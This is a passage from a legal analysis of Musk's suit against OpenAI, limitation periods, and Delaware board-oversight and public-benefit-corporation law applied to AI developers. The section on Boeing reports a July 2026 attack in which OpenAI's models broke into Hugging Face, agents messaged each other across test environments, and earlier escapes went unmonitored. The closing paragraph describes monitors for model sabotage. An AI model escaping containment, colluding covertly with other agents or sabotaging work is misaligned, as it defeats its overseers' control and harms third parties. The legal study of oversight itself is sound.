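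These rulings help donors, but they come from one trial judge, and other courts need not follow them. They also assume that Musk's gifts created a trust, a question no jury ever decided. Fortune (2025) reported after the March 2025 ruling that without a trust he would have no standing.

### The private notes

Musk's lawsuit obliged OpenAI to hand over its leaders' private writing, which critics who accuse a developer of betrayal rarely get to see. It included personal notes by Greg Brockman, a co-founder who is now OpenAI's president. In September 2017 Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, he wrote that they really wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a social purpose. He didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're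 doing b-corp then it was a lie".

Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read the notes as showing an intent to deceive. They could also show that the writer had not made up his mind, since in the same notes he called it "morally bankrupt" to convert the company without Musk, and OpenAI did not create its for-profit arm until March 2019.

Microsoft's files also hurt the defence. In 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans and doubted that they had meant to fund a closed, for-profit business. The judge allowed a claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties to proceed. She dismissed the other two claims against Microsoft that were ready for trial.

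The evidence supports the argument that courts can judge loyalty, because nobody needed to understand machine learning to ask whether Brockman meant what he told Musk. But the evidence concerned a corporate structure, and notes about whether a model was ready for release would have been harder to interpret without experts.

### What the jury could hear about safety

Gonzalez Rogers told the parties, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She cut Musk off when his testimony turned to AI and the end of the world, and told his lawyer that the risk of human extinction was outside the scope of the case.

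She had drawn the line more precisely before the trial, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Musk wanted to call Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for almost fifty years, and OpenAI wanted to exclude him. She allowed Russell to give three opinions: that AI is a powerful, transformative technology, that it carries substantial risks of misuse and malfunction unless people learn more about how to control it, and that companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks.

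The judge excluded Russell's fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction, and Musk's side conceded that Russell did not adopt them as his own. The judge held that an expert may not simply pass on what others have said, and that the numbers were more likely to prejudice the jury than to inform it.

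OpenAI had also objected that Russell offered no opinion on its own safety practices. Gonzalez Rogers replied that his evidence could still help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She was probably right, since jurors need to know why anyone would want a charity to develop AI. Still, Musk's AI safety expert would not assess whether OpenAI had been careful.

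Other evidence touched on safety less directly. Musk's lawyers presented hours of testimony about the board's 2023 dismissal of Altman, which they argued cast doubt on his commitment to the mission. The jurors also heard Kolter testify about the Safety and Security Committee. But Gonzalez Rogers kept out a former executive's social media posts about why he had left OpenAI because they were hearsay, meaning that their author would not be in court to answer questions about them.

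For a similar reason, the judge excluded the decisions of the California and Delaware attorneys general. OpenAI's witnesses could mention that it had negotiated with both offices over the restructuring, but not that neither had objected. Nobody from either office was going to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have cross-examined anyone about the decisions. She also noted that, under its own terms, the California agreement does not affect other cases. A developer that gets an attorney general's approval therefore cannot count on showing it to a jury.

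### The trial and the money

Jury selection began on 27 April 2026. The nine jurors were advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected their verdict, although she had said she was likely to follow it. By then the two fraud claims were no longer in the case. According to Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the verdict form listed three claims: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and the claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach.

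Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that OpenAI had emptied its nonprofit by moving all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the for-profit arm after 2019. He compared it to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. He said the worst step was a 2023 deal in which Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion, and that OpenAI then gave up on open source and safety and made its insiders rich. Brockman's stake was worth $30 billion by the time of the trial.

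OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given his money with "no strings attached" and had supported a for-profit arm so long as he controlled it. When the others refused him control, he left, and he sued only after starting a competitor. The lawyers also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI had made it one of the richest charities in the world, with about $200 billion, according to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*. That is a good answer to the charge that somebody stole the charity's money, but a weaker one to the charge that the charity changed its purpose, because the Queen of Angels board would also have had plenty of money for its clinics.

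The judge used the example of a hospital to instruct jurors on the difference between specific and general gifts. A gift to support research on a particular disease could create a trust, but a general gift to the hospital could not. Musk's problem was that his gifts fell somewhere between the two. OpenAI had one main project, so a gift for that project looked much like a general gift to OpenAI.

Musk wanted the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft hand over up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, to remove Altman and Brockman, and to dismantle the for-profit company. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions, roughly 3,500 times the amount he gave.

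To get there, Wazzan estimated that between 50% and 75% of OpenAI's value was due to Musk. He considered Musk's share of the early funding, the stake Musk would have had under a 2017 proposal, his stake in xAI, and what he had contributed besides money. OpenAI called this cherry-picking. Gonzalez Rogers let Wazzan testify because she had to decide whether his method was reliable enough for a court to hear, not whether she agreed with him. She left open whether the method counted some of the money twice. She had started hearing Wazzan on remedies, without the jury, when a clerk told her the jurors had finished.

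### When the clock started

The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May and reached a verdict by 10:23. They unanimously found that both claims against OpenAI were filed too late, which also disposed of the claim against Microsoft.

Musk sued on 5 August 2024, and the limitation period for breach of charitable trust was three years. That claim was therefore too late if he knew, or should have known, before 5 August 2021 that he had it. The period for unjust enrichment was two years, so the cutoff was 5 August 2022. He did not sue Microsoft until November 2024, so the claim against it had a different cutoff. The table lists the main events that the two sides argued over.

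| Date | Event | What the parties made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk suspects that the others are "swindling" him and stops his quarterly gifts | OpenAI: he knew. Musk: Altman and Brockman then reassured him |
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for a for-profit arm, and Musk does not reply | OpenAI: he had the plan in writing |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the for-profit arm | OpenAI: the change was public. Musk: the announcement left out the facts that mattered |
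| July 2019 and March 2021 | Microsoft invests $1 billion, then $2 billion | Musk: neither deal was a problem |
| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI, and makes his last payment | Microsoft: he knew enough to sue |
| 5 August 2021 | Cutoff for the charitable trust claim | |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion | Musk: this was the breach, or the first he knew of it |

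Musk argued that OpenAI had changed so gradually that nobody could have seen the full change until 2023. Some evidence supports this. When OpenAI announced the for-profit arm, Altman wrote to Musk that investors understood "they should never expect a profit". But the arm's investors could collect more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received the rest, and there is no evidence that Altman told Musk this or how much the nonprofit had transferred. In January, Gonzalez Rogers thought this was enough for a jury to consider. The jurors evidently thought Musk had seen enough before 2023, and his own post about Microsoft must have been hard to explain.

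The defendants had to argue both that the alleged betrayal was obvious by 2021 and that it had never happened. Local News Matters correctly observed that these positions do not quite contradict each other, because a person can know all the facts on which he later bases a claim and the claim can still be a bad one.

### "Calendar technicality" or "substantive" decision

Musk complained that the judge and jury had ruled only on a "calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). He called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" and said it showed that Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors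 never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

The verdict form supports Musk on the main point. The jurors answered two of its eight questions. They skipped those on whether anybody had breached a trust or profited unjustly. They also skipped OpenAI's defences that Musk's delay had unfairly harmed it and that his own misconduct should count against him. Some coverage got this wrong, including MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026), which reported a verdict that the defendants "did not breach" the trust.

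Savitt was right that the jury decided a question of fact. To find the claims late, it had to conclude that Musk knew or should have known enough by the cutoff dates, which meant rejecting his account of his own state of mind. But the jury did not find that he had kept his claims in reserve as a weapon, an issue closer to the defences it skipped. Savitt also told reporters that the jury had found Musk's "stories" false and that OpenAI is a "mission-driven organization", but none of the jury's answers support the second claim.

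The finding is also specific to Musk. He was a co-founder, Altman sent him drafts, and he followed the company closely enough to complain about it in public. What he should have known by August 2021 does not settle what another donor should have known.

### Time limits and gradual change

Suppose a developer tests each new model for twelve weeks, then ten, then eight, and five years later for three days. A donor who sues over the first cut will look absurd, because ten weeks may be plenty. If the donor waits until the last cut, they may be told that the pattern was visible years ago. Musk faced both problems. If he had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still controlled the new company and that investors' returns were capped. By 2024, it could argue that he should have sued in 2019.

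There are still good reasons for time limits. Witnesses forget, and people make commitments based on what they think is settled. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023, and employees had taken jobs there in return for a share of its profits. A deadline also stops a claimant from waiting to see whether a venture succeeds before deciding that it was a betrayal. OpenAI accused Musk of doing this, and his bid of more than $97 billion for its assets in February 2025 did not help his case.

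One answer is to treat a repeated wrong as a series, with a separate deadline for each part. A tenant whose landlord overcharges her every month can often sue over the recent months even if she is too late for the first. Molo tried something similar when he told the jury that the 2023 Microsoft deal was a "horse of a different color" from the earlier ones. The approach might work better for safety claims than it did for Musk. Each model release is a separate decision with its own test results, so a court could examine the latest one without deciding when the decline began. But the claimant could probably win a remedy only for that release, not for the decline that led to it.

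The time limit for suing also depends on who is suing, because a developer's test results and computing budgets are mostly secret. An outsider who learned of them only when an employee leaked a memo would have a better excuse for delay than Musk had, while an insider would have a worse one. Directors and founders are the most likely to notice a betrayal, so they also have the least time to sue.

Openness has a similar drawback, because the more a developer tells the public about a change, the sooner the time limit for suing starts to run for everyone. OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring was reported around the world, so if the same three-year period applied, a donor who thought it broke the terms of a gift would probably have until October 2028 to sue. Dated commitments can help, because breaking a promise to give notice or publish a report is a new wrong with a clear date, even if it follows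 a long decline.

### The appeal

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot". Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that she would also have to rule in writing because the jury was only advisory. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk announced he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

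An appeal would be difficult. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge called it a question of fact when Musk should have known of his claim. Appeal courts seldom disturb findings of that kind. His lawyers would have a better chance if they found a legal error, perhaps in the judge's instructions to the jury on a breach that happens in stages. Even a successful appeal would not establish that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The case would probably have to go back to Oakland, because nobody has made a finding on the other six questions.

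## How far judges would defer to an AI company's board

Even if a claimant sues in time, a judge may decline to look closely at what the directors did. Delaware law governs Anthropic's board and both of OpenAI's, and Delaware's courts separate how directors ought to behave from how strictly a court will check. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* quotes a 2013 ruling that calls these the standard of conduct and the standard of review. For example, a director who reads only the summary of a safety report before she votes has fallen short of the standard of conduct, but a court that applies the business judgment rule will probably let her vote stand.

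### When deference ends

Directors lose the protection of the business judgment rule if they have a conflict of interest, act in bad faith or are grossly careless. Courts treat a complete failure to oversee the company as a kind of bad faith. Most large Delaware companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a well-advised plaintiff will look for one of the other grounds.

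Personal loyalty can bias a director as well as money can. A stockholder who sues on the company's behalf normally has to show that too many of the directors are biased for the board to decide fairly whether the company should sue. A stockholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell needed eight such directors, and the trial court counted seven. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) found an eighth, W.J. Rankin. Rankin had started as assistant to the previous chief executive and risen to chief financial officer, and the family that ran the company had led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after him. The trial court thought him independent because he had once voted against the current chief executive on a question of governance. Strine thought that deciding to sue somebody is a much bigger step than voting against him. A judge can settle this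 kind of question about a director's independence from a career history and a list of donors.

### Caremark and the duty to hear bad news

Of all the exceptions, an oversight claim fits a safety failure best, because it doesn't require the directors to have decided anything. The claim comes from a case about Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after the authorities accused it of illegally paying doctors to refer patients. Stockholders said the board should have caught this. In 1996 William Allen, then Delaware's chancellor, approved a settlement that gave them very little, because he thought the directors had probably done nothing wrong. But he said directors would be at fault for an "utter failure to attempt" to make sure that the company had a reasonable system for reporting problems to the board. He left the system's level of detail to the board's business judgment.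 He called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in 2006, in Stone v. Ritter. Directors act in bad faith if they set up no reporting system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. The stockholders lost. Their bank had paid $50 million in fines because employees had not followed a law against money laundering, but the board had approved procedures for obeying that law and received regular reports on them.

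Most plaintiffs lost for a similar reason. According to Strine, they usually had to concede that the board had a relevant committee, a reporting routine or an outside auditor. General Motors' directors escaped liability in 2015, although customers had died, because the company had a system for reporting risks to the board and the plaintiffs were in effect arguing that it should have been better.

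### What Blue Bell's directors did not do

Listeria bacteria spread through Blue Bell's factories and into its ice cream, and three people died in 2015. The company recalled everything it made and laid off more than a third of its workers. A stockholder used his right to inspect the company's records to obtain the board's minutes, and he based his case on what was missing from them.

The company had ten positive tests for listeria in 2014. Two came back in late January, days before a board meeting whose minutes do not mention them. The board discussed sanitation only once that year, in September, when a manager told the directors that an outside audit had gone well. On 13 February 2015, the company learned that Texas officials had found listeria in its products. The board met six days later and did not discuss it. According to the complaint, the directors did not talk about the problem until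 after the first recall, and then left the response to management.

The trial court dismissed the claim because it thought the stockholder was complaining about how well the company's controls worked. The Supreme Court reversed. Strine said the justices were asking whether the directors had tried to create a board-level system, not how effective it was, and the complaint suggested that they had not tried. No committee dealt with food safety, no rule required managers to report on it, and the board had no regular time for discussing it.

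The justices could call food safety "mission critical" because they knew that ice cream was the company's only real product and that unsafe ice cream would ruin it. They did not need to know how listeria survives in a drain or how often a factory should clean its pipes, or to find that a better board would have saved anyone.

The directors replied that Blue Bell worked under federal and state food rules, gave its employees safety manuals and let inspectors in regularly. Strine answered that this showed managers following routine requirements but did not show that the board had any way of hearing about safety. An AI developer's directors could expect the same answer if they pointed to a published safety framework that they had never discussed.

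### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing everyone on board. Stockholders sued the directors for the billions of dollars the company had lost. Vice Chancellor Zurn let the oversight claim against them go ahead in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021).

According to the complaint, Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but focused on financial risk. It never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX, from the start of the plane's development until regulators grounded it. A former director had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. Regulators had given the board reasons to want such tools, including a 2015 settlement in which Boeing agreed to pay $12 million over quality control and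 other failings.

Zurn found that the stockholders had adequately alleged both kinds of oversight failure. As The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) summarizes the decision, the board had no safety oversight before the first crash and ignored red flags between the first and the second. Her opinion says that the plane's software relied on a single faulty sensor, but she took this from other investigations, and nobody asked her to rule on the design. The board's alleged failings would have been the same whichever part of the plane was faulty.

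Neither case reached a finding that directors had breached their duty. Both courts were deciding whether a lawsuit could continue, so they had to treat the stockholders' allegations as true. Still, after the suit against them survived that stage, Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has had written powers since September 2024, so a claim that the company's directors set up no oversight system would probably fail. A claim that they ignored warnings has more support because of the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In May, OpenAI staff had noticed AI agents from separate test environments sending each other messages, but did not understand what it meant. OpenAI did not run its monitors of the models' reasoning on the tests involved. When Not For Private Gain wrote about the attack in September,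 it did not know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. If the committee knew and did nothing, its position would resemble that of Boeing's board between the crashes. If nobody was required to tell it, the better comparison is Blue Bell. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack, which is a good response to a warning but does not show what the committee knew beforehand.

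Directors of an AI company would also argue that they face business risks, not legal ones. Citigroup's directors won partly on this ground, whereas Blue Bell and Boeing were subject to detailed safety laws. Few laws specify how safe an AI model must be. California's law on frontier AI partly helps plaintiffs counter this argument, since a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own published framework, but how much it helps depends on what the developer chose to commit to in that framework.

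The oversight claim also does little for critics concerned about harm to the public, because it compensates the company rather than the people who were hurt. Zurn acknowledged that the main victims were the passengers and their families, and that it might seem callous to turn to the stockholders. But the claim belonged to Boeing and covered Boeing's losses. If an AI model badly hurt strangers and cost its developer nothing, the company would have no loss to recover.

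### Charities: Oberly v. Kirby

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity without stockholders, and the leading Delaware case on such charities began as a family dispute over control of a foundation. Fred M. Kirby set up the foundation in 1931, and by the 1980s his grandson, also called Fred, ran it with a brother and two sisters. In 1984 the younger Fred secretly gave his wife and four children the power to elect directors, and in 1986 they helped him vote his siblings off the board. The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general joined them.

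In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Justice Walsh wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that judges cannot second-guess the wisdom of a charity's directors any more than that of a company's. But a charity has a limited purpose, so its directors have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the assets. They have no power to do anything that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals. Fred Kirby, who ran the foundation in the case, passed this test. His conduct might have shown "a lack of brotherly regard", but the foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million under him, and nobody had shown that its beneficiaries suffered. For eleven years he had also been the only person with the power to elect directors, though the charter required at least three such people. Walsh thought a timely suit over this breach would have succeeded, but Fred had since filled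 the vacancies.

The attorney general also challenged a 1985 deal in which the foundation swapped 1.1 million shares in Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired, for 2.1 million American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four foundation directors held large blocks of Alleghany stock, and the foundation hired no investment bank to judge the price. Walsh held that when a charity's directors are on both sides of a deal, either independent directors must approve it or the interested ones must prove in court that it was entirely fair. The foundation had no independent directors, but its directors won because the two sides had exchanged the shares at market prices and the alternatives would have brought the foundation less.

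Walsh applied this rule instead of trust law, which virtually prohibits such deals, because the founder had chosen to set up a corporation. A Delaware judge would therefore be more lenient toward OpenAI's Foundation than a California judge who treats its assets as held in trust.

He also made the attorney general responsible for challenging unfair deals, and said that an attorney general who does not challenge a deal effectively approves it on the beneficiaries' behalf. The attorney general had himself objected to making the public depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". That objection looks stronger when the charity controls one of the most valuable companies in the world.

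In its open letter against OpenAI's first restructuring plan, Not For Private Gain argued that ending the nonprofit's control would pose the "palpable and identifiable threat" that Walsh described. The test suits a change like that, which is visible in the company's legal documents, but it is poorly suited to a model release when engineers disagree about how much the release raises a risk.

### Public benefit corporations

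OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are public benefit corporations. Section 365 of the Delaware Code protects their directors' decisions about balancing profit against other interests if those decisions are informed, disinterested and ones a sensible person could approve. According to Simmerman and colleagues, the judge in the first case to apply this protection read the last condition as ruling out only corporate waste. Waste means something close to giving the company's property away for nothing, so very few decisions would fail this condition.

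Under Section 365, owning the company's shares also does not by itself give a director a conflict in a balancing decision. A director with $50 million of stock can vote on whether to release a profitable model, and a plaintiff would need more than her shareholding to disqualify her.

Section 367 requires stockholders bringing a balancing claim to own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. They must hold the shares on the day they sue and, under the ordinary rules for suits on a company's behalf, must also have held shares when the wrong happened, so nobody can buy a stake after a reckless release in order to challenge it. Small investors can pool their holdings, and at a listed company a few dozen of them could reach $2 million. At OpenAI, which has not yet listed its shares, the few stockholders who could reach 2% mostly want a return on their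 money.

The first written decision on the duties of directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) came thirteen years after Delaware's PBC statute. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* describes the case law as still scarce, although nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs are publicly traded or about to be. The decision concerned a $20 million rescue of MPower Financing (Morris Nichols' *Chancery Dismisses Stockholder Challenge to PBC Change-of-Control Financing* (2026) gives the lender's side). The judge said he might review a PBC's sale of control more closely than its other decisions, but thought the directors would have passed closer review too. No court has yet ruled on a claim that a PBC's directors neglected its public benefit. That could be because PBCs have behaved well or because the people who would object don't own enough shares to sue.

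### OpenAI's mission-only rule

The mission-only rule keeps shareholders' interests out of safety and security decisions. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it is in the certificate of incorporation of OpenAI's operating company and also covers members of the Safety and Security Committee.

The rule could reduce deference a good deal. The statute protects decisions that involve balancing, and a plaintiff could argue that OpenAI's directors have nothing to balance on safety. She could also argue that the 2% threshold doesn't apply, because it covers suits to enforce the balancing requirement. The ordinary business judgment rule would remain, but it does not let directors do what the certificate forbids. No court has considered these arguments, and OpenAI would presumably reply that its directors are still running a PBC and keep a PBC's protections.

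OpenAI's best evidence that the rule works comes from Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. He testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, that it had often asked for more data, which also held up models, and that nobody had pushed back. His account is encouraging, but he was defending his own committee, and it does not show why the committee let the other models through.

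### One set of people on two boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. On safety decisions, this overlap matters less in law than critics suggest, because directors must put the mission first in both roles. It matters more when the Foundation has to judge the company's board. If that board broke the mission-only rule, the Foundation could replace its members, but nine people would be voting on whether to remove themselves. Walsh wrote that the key to upholding a conflicted deal was approval by a neutral body. In a deal between the Foundation and the company, only Kolter and Paul Christiano could easily give that approval.

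When the restructuring closed, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the nonprofit "remains in control" of the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Before three more directors joined in 2026, OpenAI described every Foundation director except Altman as independent. It also agreed to give directors who sit on both boards annual training in their duties to each. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the control "illusory," arguing that the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony has since weakened that claim, but Weissman's point about independence stands, because a director can be independent of the managers and still have spent years helping the company grow.

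### Directors' stakes in OpenAI's business partners

The *OpenAI Report Card*, by critics of the restructuring, lists the directors' outside interests. About two months after the 2025 commitments, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, the director Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares. Altman also had a stake worth about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that was discussing selling power to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain.

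On this count, five of the nine people on both boards have some tie to a firm that deals with OpenAI. Some of these ties matter much more than others. The chief executive of a bank that buys ChatGPT for its staff has little reason to want a model released early, but someone who owns shares in a chip supplier gains if OpenAI grows faster. A judge would look at each person separately, as Strine did with Rankin.

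The *Report Card* calls the pattern self-dealing and includes no reply from OpenAI. OpenAI's general answer is that it promised the attorneys general strong conflict policies and fully independent audit, pay and nominating committees. It counts Taylor and D'Angelo as independent. Under the agreement, the company's own board decides who is independent, but a judge hearing a conflict claim would decide that for herself. Owning part of a supplier is not a breach. If directors without a stake in Cerebras approved its contract, knowing about the others' shares, she would probably defer to them. Otherwise, the interested directors would have to prove that the terms were fair.

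### An invented release decision

In a hypothetical case, safety staff at an AI developer estimate a 3% chance that a new model will help somebody shut down a region's electricity grid. The company's internal limit is 1%. More work would bring the risk down to the limit, but the delay would cost $2 billion in sales. The directors read the staff's report, question the staff for three hours and vote to release the model, recording the $2 billion in the minutes as their reason. Somebody with standing then sues before the legal deadline.

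| Claim | What the judge asks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company, business judgment rule | Were the directors informed, free of conflicts and acting in good faith? | They win |
| Same company, but most directors own shares in a supplier that earns more after the release | Can they prove that the decision was fair to the company? | Open |
| Oversight claim, after the grid goes down | Did the board have a way of hearing about the danger, and did it knowingly ignore what it heard? | They probably win |
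| PBC, balancing duty | Were they informed and free of conflicts, and could any sensible person approve? | They probably win |
| PBC with a mission-only rule for safety | Did they count the money? | They lose |

In an ordinary company, the 1% limit is the company's own rule, and the board can usually set it aside. Waiting would cost $2 billion and reduce the risk of disaster by two percentage points, so releasing the model now makes sense for stockholders if the disaster would cost the company less than $100 billion. The judge would check only that the directors had considered the risk, without doing this calculation herself. The result could change if the law required the company to follow a framework containing the limit, because directors who knowingly break the law for profit act in bad faith.

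If most of the directors have a conflict of interest, they have to defend the decision itself. They could have avoided this by leaving the vote to colleagues without a stake. Walsh could compare the Kirbys' swap with that day's share prices, but there is no market price for two percentage points of risk, so the judge would need experts to tell her whether 3% was a sound estimate and what a disaster would cost. Even with their help, she would be asking whether the release was fair to the company, and a release that is fair to the company can still be terrible for people who depend on the grid.

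Oddly, the oversight claim works much better against directors who don't ask about a risk than against directors who ask and go ahead anyway. The 3% estimate reached the board and the board discussed it, so the reporting system worked. The plaintiff would call the estimate a red flag, and the directors would reply that they spent three hours on it. If managers had kept the estimate to themselves, and no rule had required them to pass it on, the directors would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's. They could well lose, although they knew less and the model was the same.

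Directors of a PBC must also consider people outside the company. If the disaster would cost the company $50 billion and everyone else $250 billion, the extra risk costs the company $1 billion on average, which is less than the $2 billion it would lose by waiting. The average cost to everyone, including the company, is $6 billion, so a director who gave outsiders equal weight would wait. But the statute does not require her to give them equal weight, and a judge would accept any balance that a sensible person could have struck. The plaintiff's better argument is that the minutes mention only money, so the directors never balanced anything. Nobody made that argument in the MPower case, and a judge might accept it. Even then, directors without a conflict of interest would probably not have to pay damages.

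Under the mission-only rule, the directors should not have discussed the $2 billion. The judge can find a breach from the minutes without knowing whether 3% was accurate or 1% was a sensible limit. This is the only one of the five claims that the directors lose because of the reason they gave.

The directors' lawyers would warn them not to give that reason next time. The minutes might instead record that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead, or that the company needed the revenue to pay for safety research. OpenAI's lawyers made a similar argument in 2025, when they told California's attorney general that investors' money served the mission. If judges accepted such reasons without question, the rule would forbid almost nothing. A judge would have to decide whether the directors believed the reason they gave. She could ask whether anyone raised it before the vote, whether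 the board had looked into what the competitor was doing, and how much of the $2 billion it planned to spend on safety.

At OpenAI, an attorney general would probably have to bring that case. The Foundation could object too, but nine of its eleven directors would have taken part in the decision.

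## Whether judges can weigh technical safety evidence

In the hypothetical release case, the directors lost under the mission-only rule because their minutes recorded money as the reason for the release, so the judge did not have to decide whether the staff's 3% estimate was sound. Judges cannot always avoid that kind of question. Directors with a conflict of interest would have to defend the release itself, and even directors without one may disagree with a plaintiff about what a safety test showed. Musk's trial offers little guidance because the judge excluded most evidence about AI's dangers. But courts have decades of experience with disputed science in other fields, and some of it is closely relevant to AI.

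### How technical evidence reaches a court

In an American lawsuit, each side hires its own experts. Suppose an attorney general claims that a developer released a model after tests showed it could break into hospital networks. Her expert testifies that the results were alarming. The developer's expert testifies that a competent hacker could have done as much without the model. Lawyers cross-examine both, and then a judge or jury who knows much less than either expert has to decide which one to believe.

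The judge first screens the experts, in federal court under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under the wording in force since December 2023, the side calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied (Trial Magazine, 2025).

The Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for screening scientific testimony in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects. It told them to consider whether the expert's theory can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often the method errs, and how widely the field accepts it. FindLaw's *Assisting the Court* points out that few judges are experts in any science, so they have to learn enough of the field to apply these criteria.

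The appeal judges who got the case back were unhappy about this. *When Law Calls, Does Science Answer?* quotes Judge Alex Kozinski's remark that they were "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses". He relied heavily on whether the families' experts had done their research independently or for the lawsuit, which he could judge without scientific training. They had done it for the lawsuit, and the families lost. That test would be less useful in a case about a new AI model, because hardly anyone outside the developer will have studied the model before the dispute begins.

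Delaware's courts also follow Daubert, but screening expert testimony matters less in the Court of Chancery, where most suits against directors would go. That court has no juries, so the same judge decides whether to admit the testimony and how much weight to give it.

A judge who distrusts both sides' experts can appoint her own under Rule 706, but judges rarely do. Cecil and Willging (1993) surveyed and interviewed federal judges for *Court-Appointed Experts* and found that only about a fifth had ever appointed one. Many thought appointments suited only exceptional cases, had trouble finding a neutral expert, or did not want to take control of the evidence away from the parties. When judges did appoint an expert, the outcome nearly always agreed with the expert's view. The choice of expert might therefore largely decide an AI case, and a neutral one may be hard to find because many of the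 people who know most about the strongest models work for a few developers, used to work for them, or own their shares.

A judge can appoint a special master, usually a lawyer or specialist, to handle part of a case and report back. The special master could, for example, review a developer's confidential test records and tell the judge which ones matter.

### What judges understand about studies and numbers

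*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative random sample of 400 state judges about the Daubert criteria. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role in screening experts, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability (whether evidence could in principle prove a theory wrong), and about as few could explain how to use an error rate. Most did much better on peer review and general acceptance, which depend on other scientists' opinions and don't require judges to examine the science themselves.

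Explaining a concept to an interviewer is harder than using it, so the survey may make judges look worse than they are. The psychologists Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff avoided this problem in an experiment published in 2000. They gave 144 Florida judges a description of a sexual harassment case in which an expert wanted to testify about a study. Some judges read about a sound study, and others read a version with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The judges were about as willing to admit the flawed studies as the sound one.

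Judges also have trouble with numbers. In a 2001 paper, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich described giving 167 federal magistrate judges a problem about a barrel that had fallen from a warehouse and hit a passer-by. In the problem, workers secure barrels carelessly one time in 1,000. A carelessly secured barrel has a 90% chance of breaking loose, compared with 1% for a properly secured one. The judges had to estimate the probability that carelessness caused the accident.

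Of 100,000 barrels, workers would secure 100 carelessly, and 90 of those would break loose. Of the other 99,900, about 999 would break loose. So carelessness accounts for 90 of the 1,089 accidents, or roughly 8%. About 40% of the judges chose the right range, 0 to 25%, and about as many chose the highest range, 76 to 100%.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. A developer might run a monitor that catches 90% of a model's attempts at sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of its harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 is sabotage, about 92% of the alarms are false. A plaintiff could make a board that ignored such an alarm look reckless, and many judges would probably believe her unless the developer's expert explained why most of the alarms are false.

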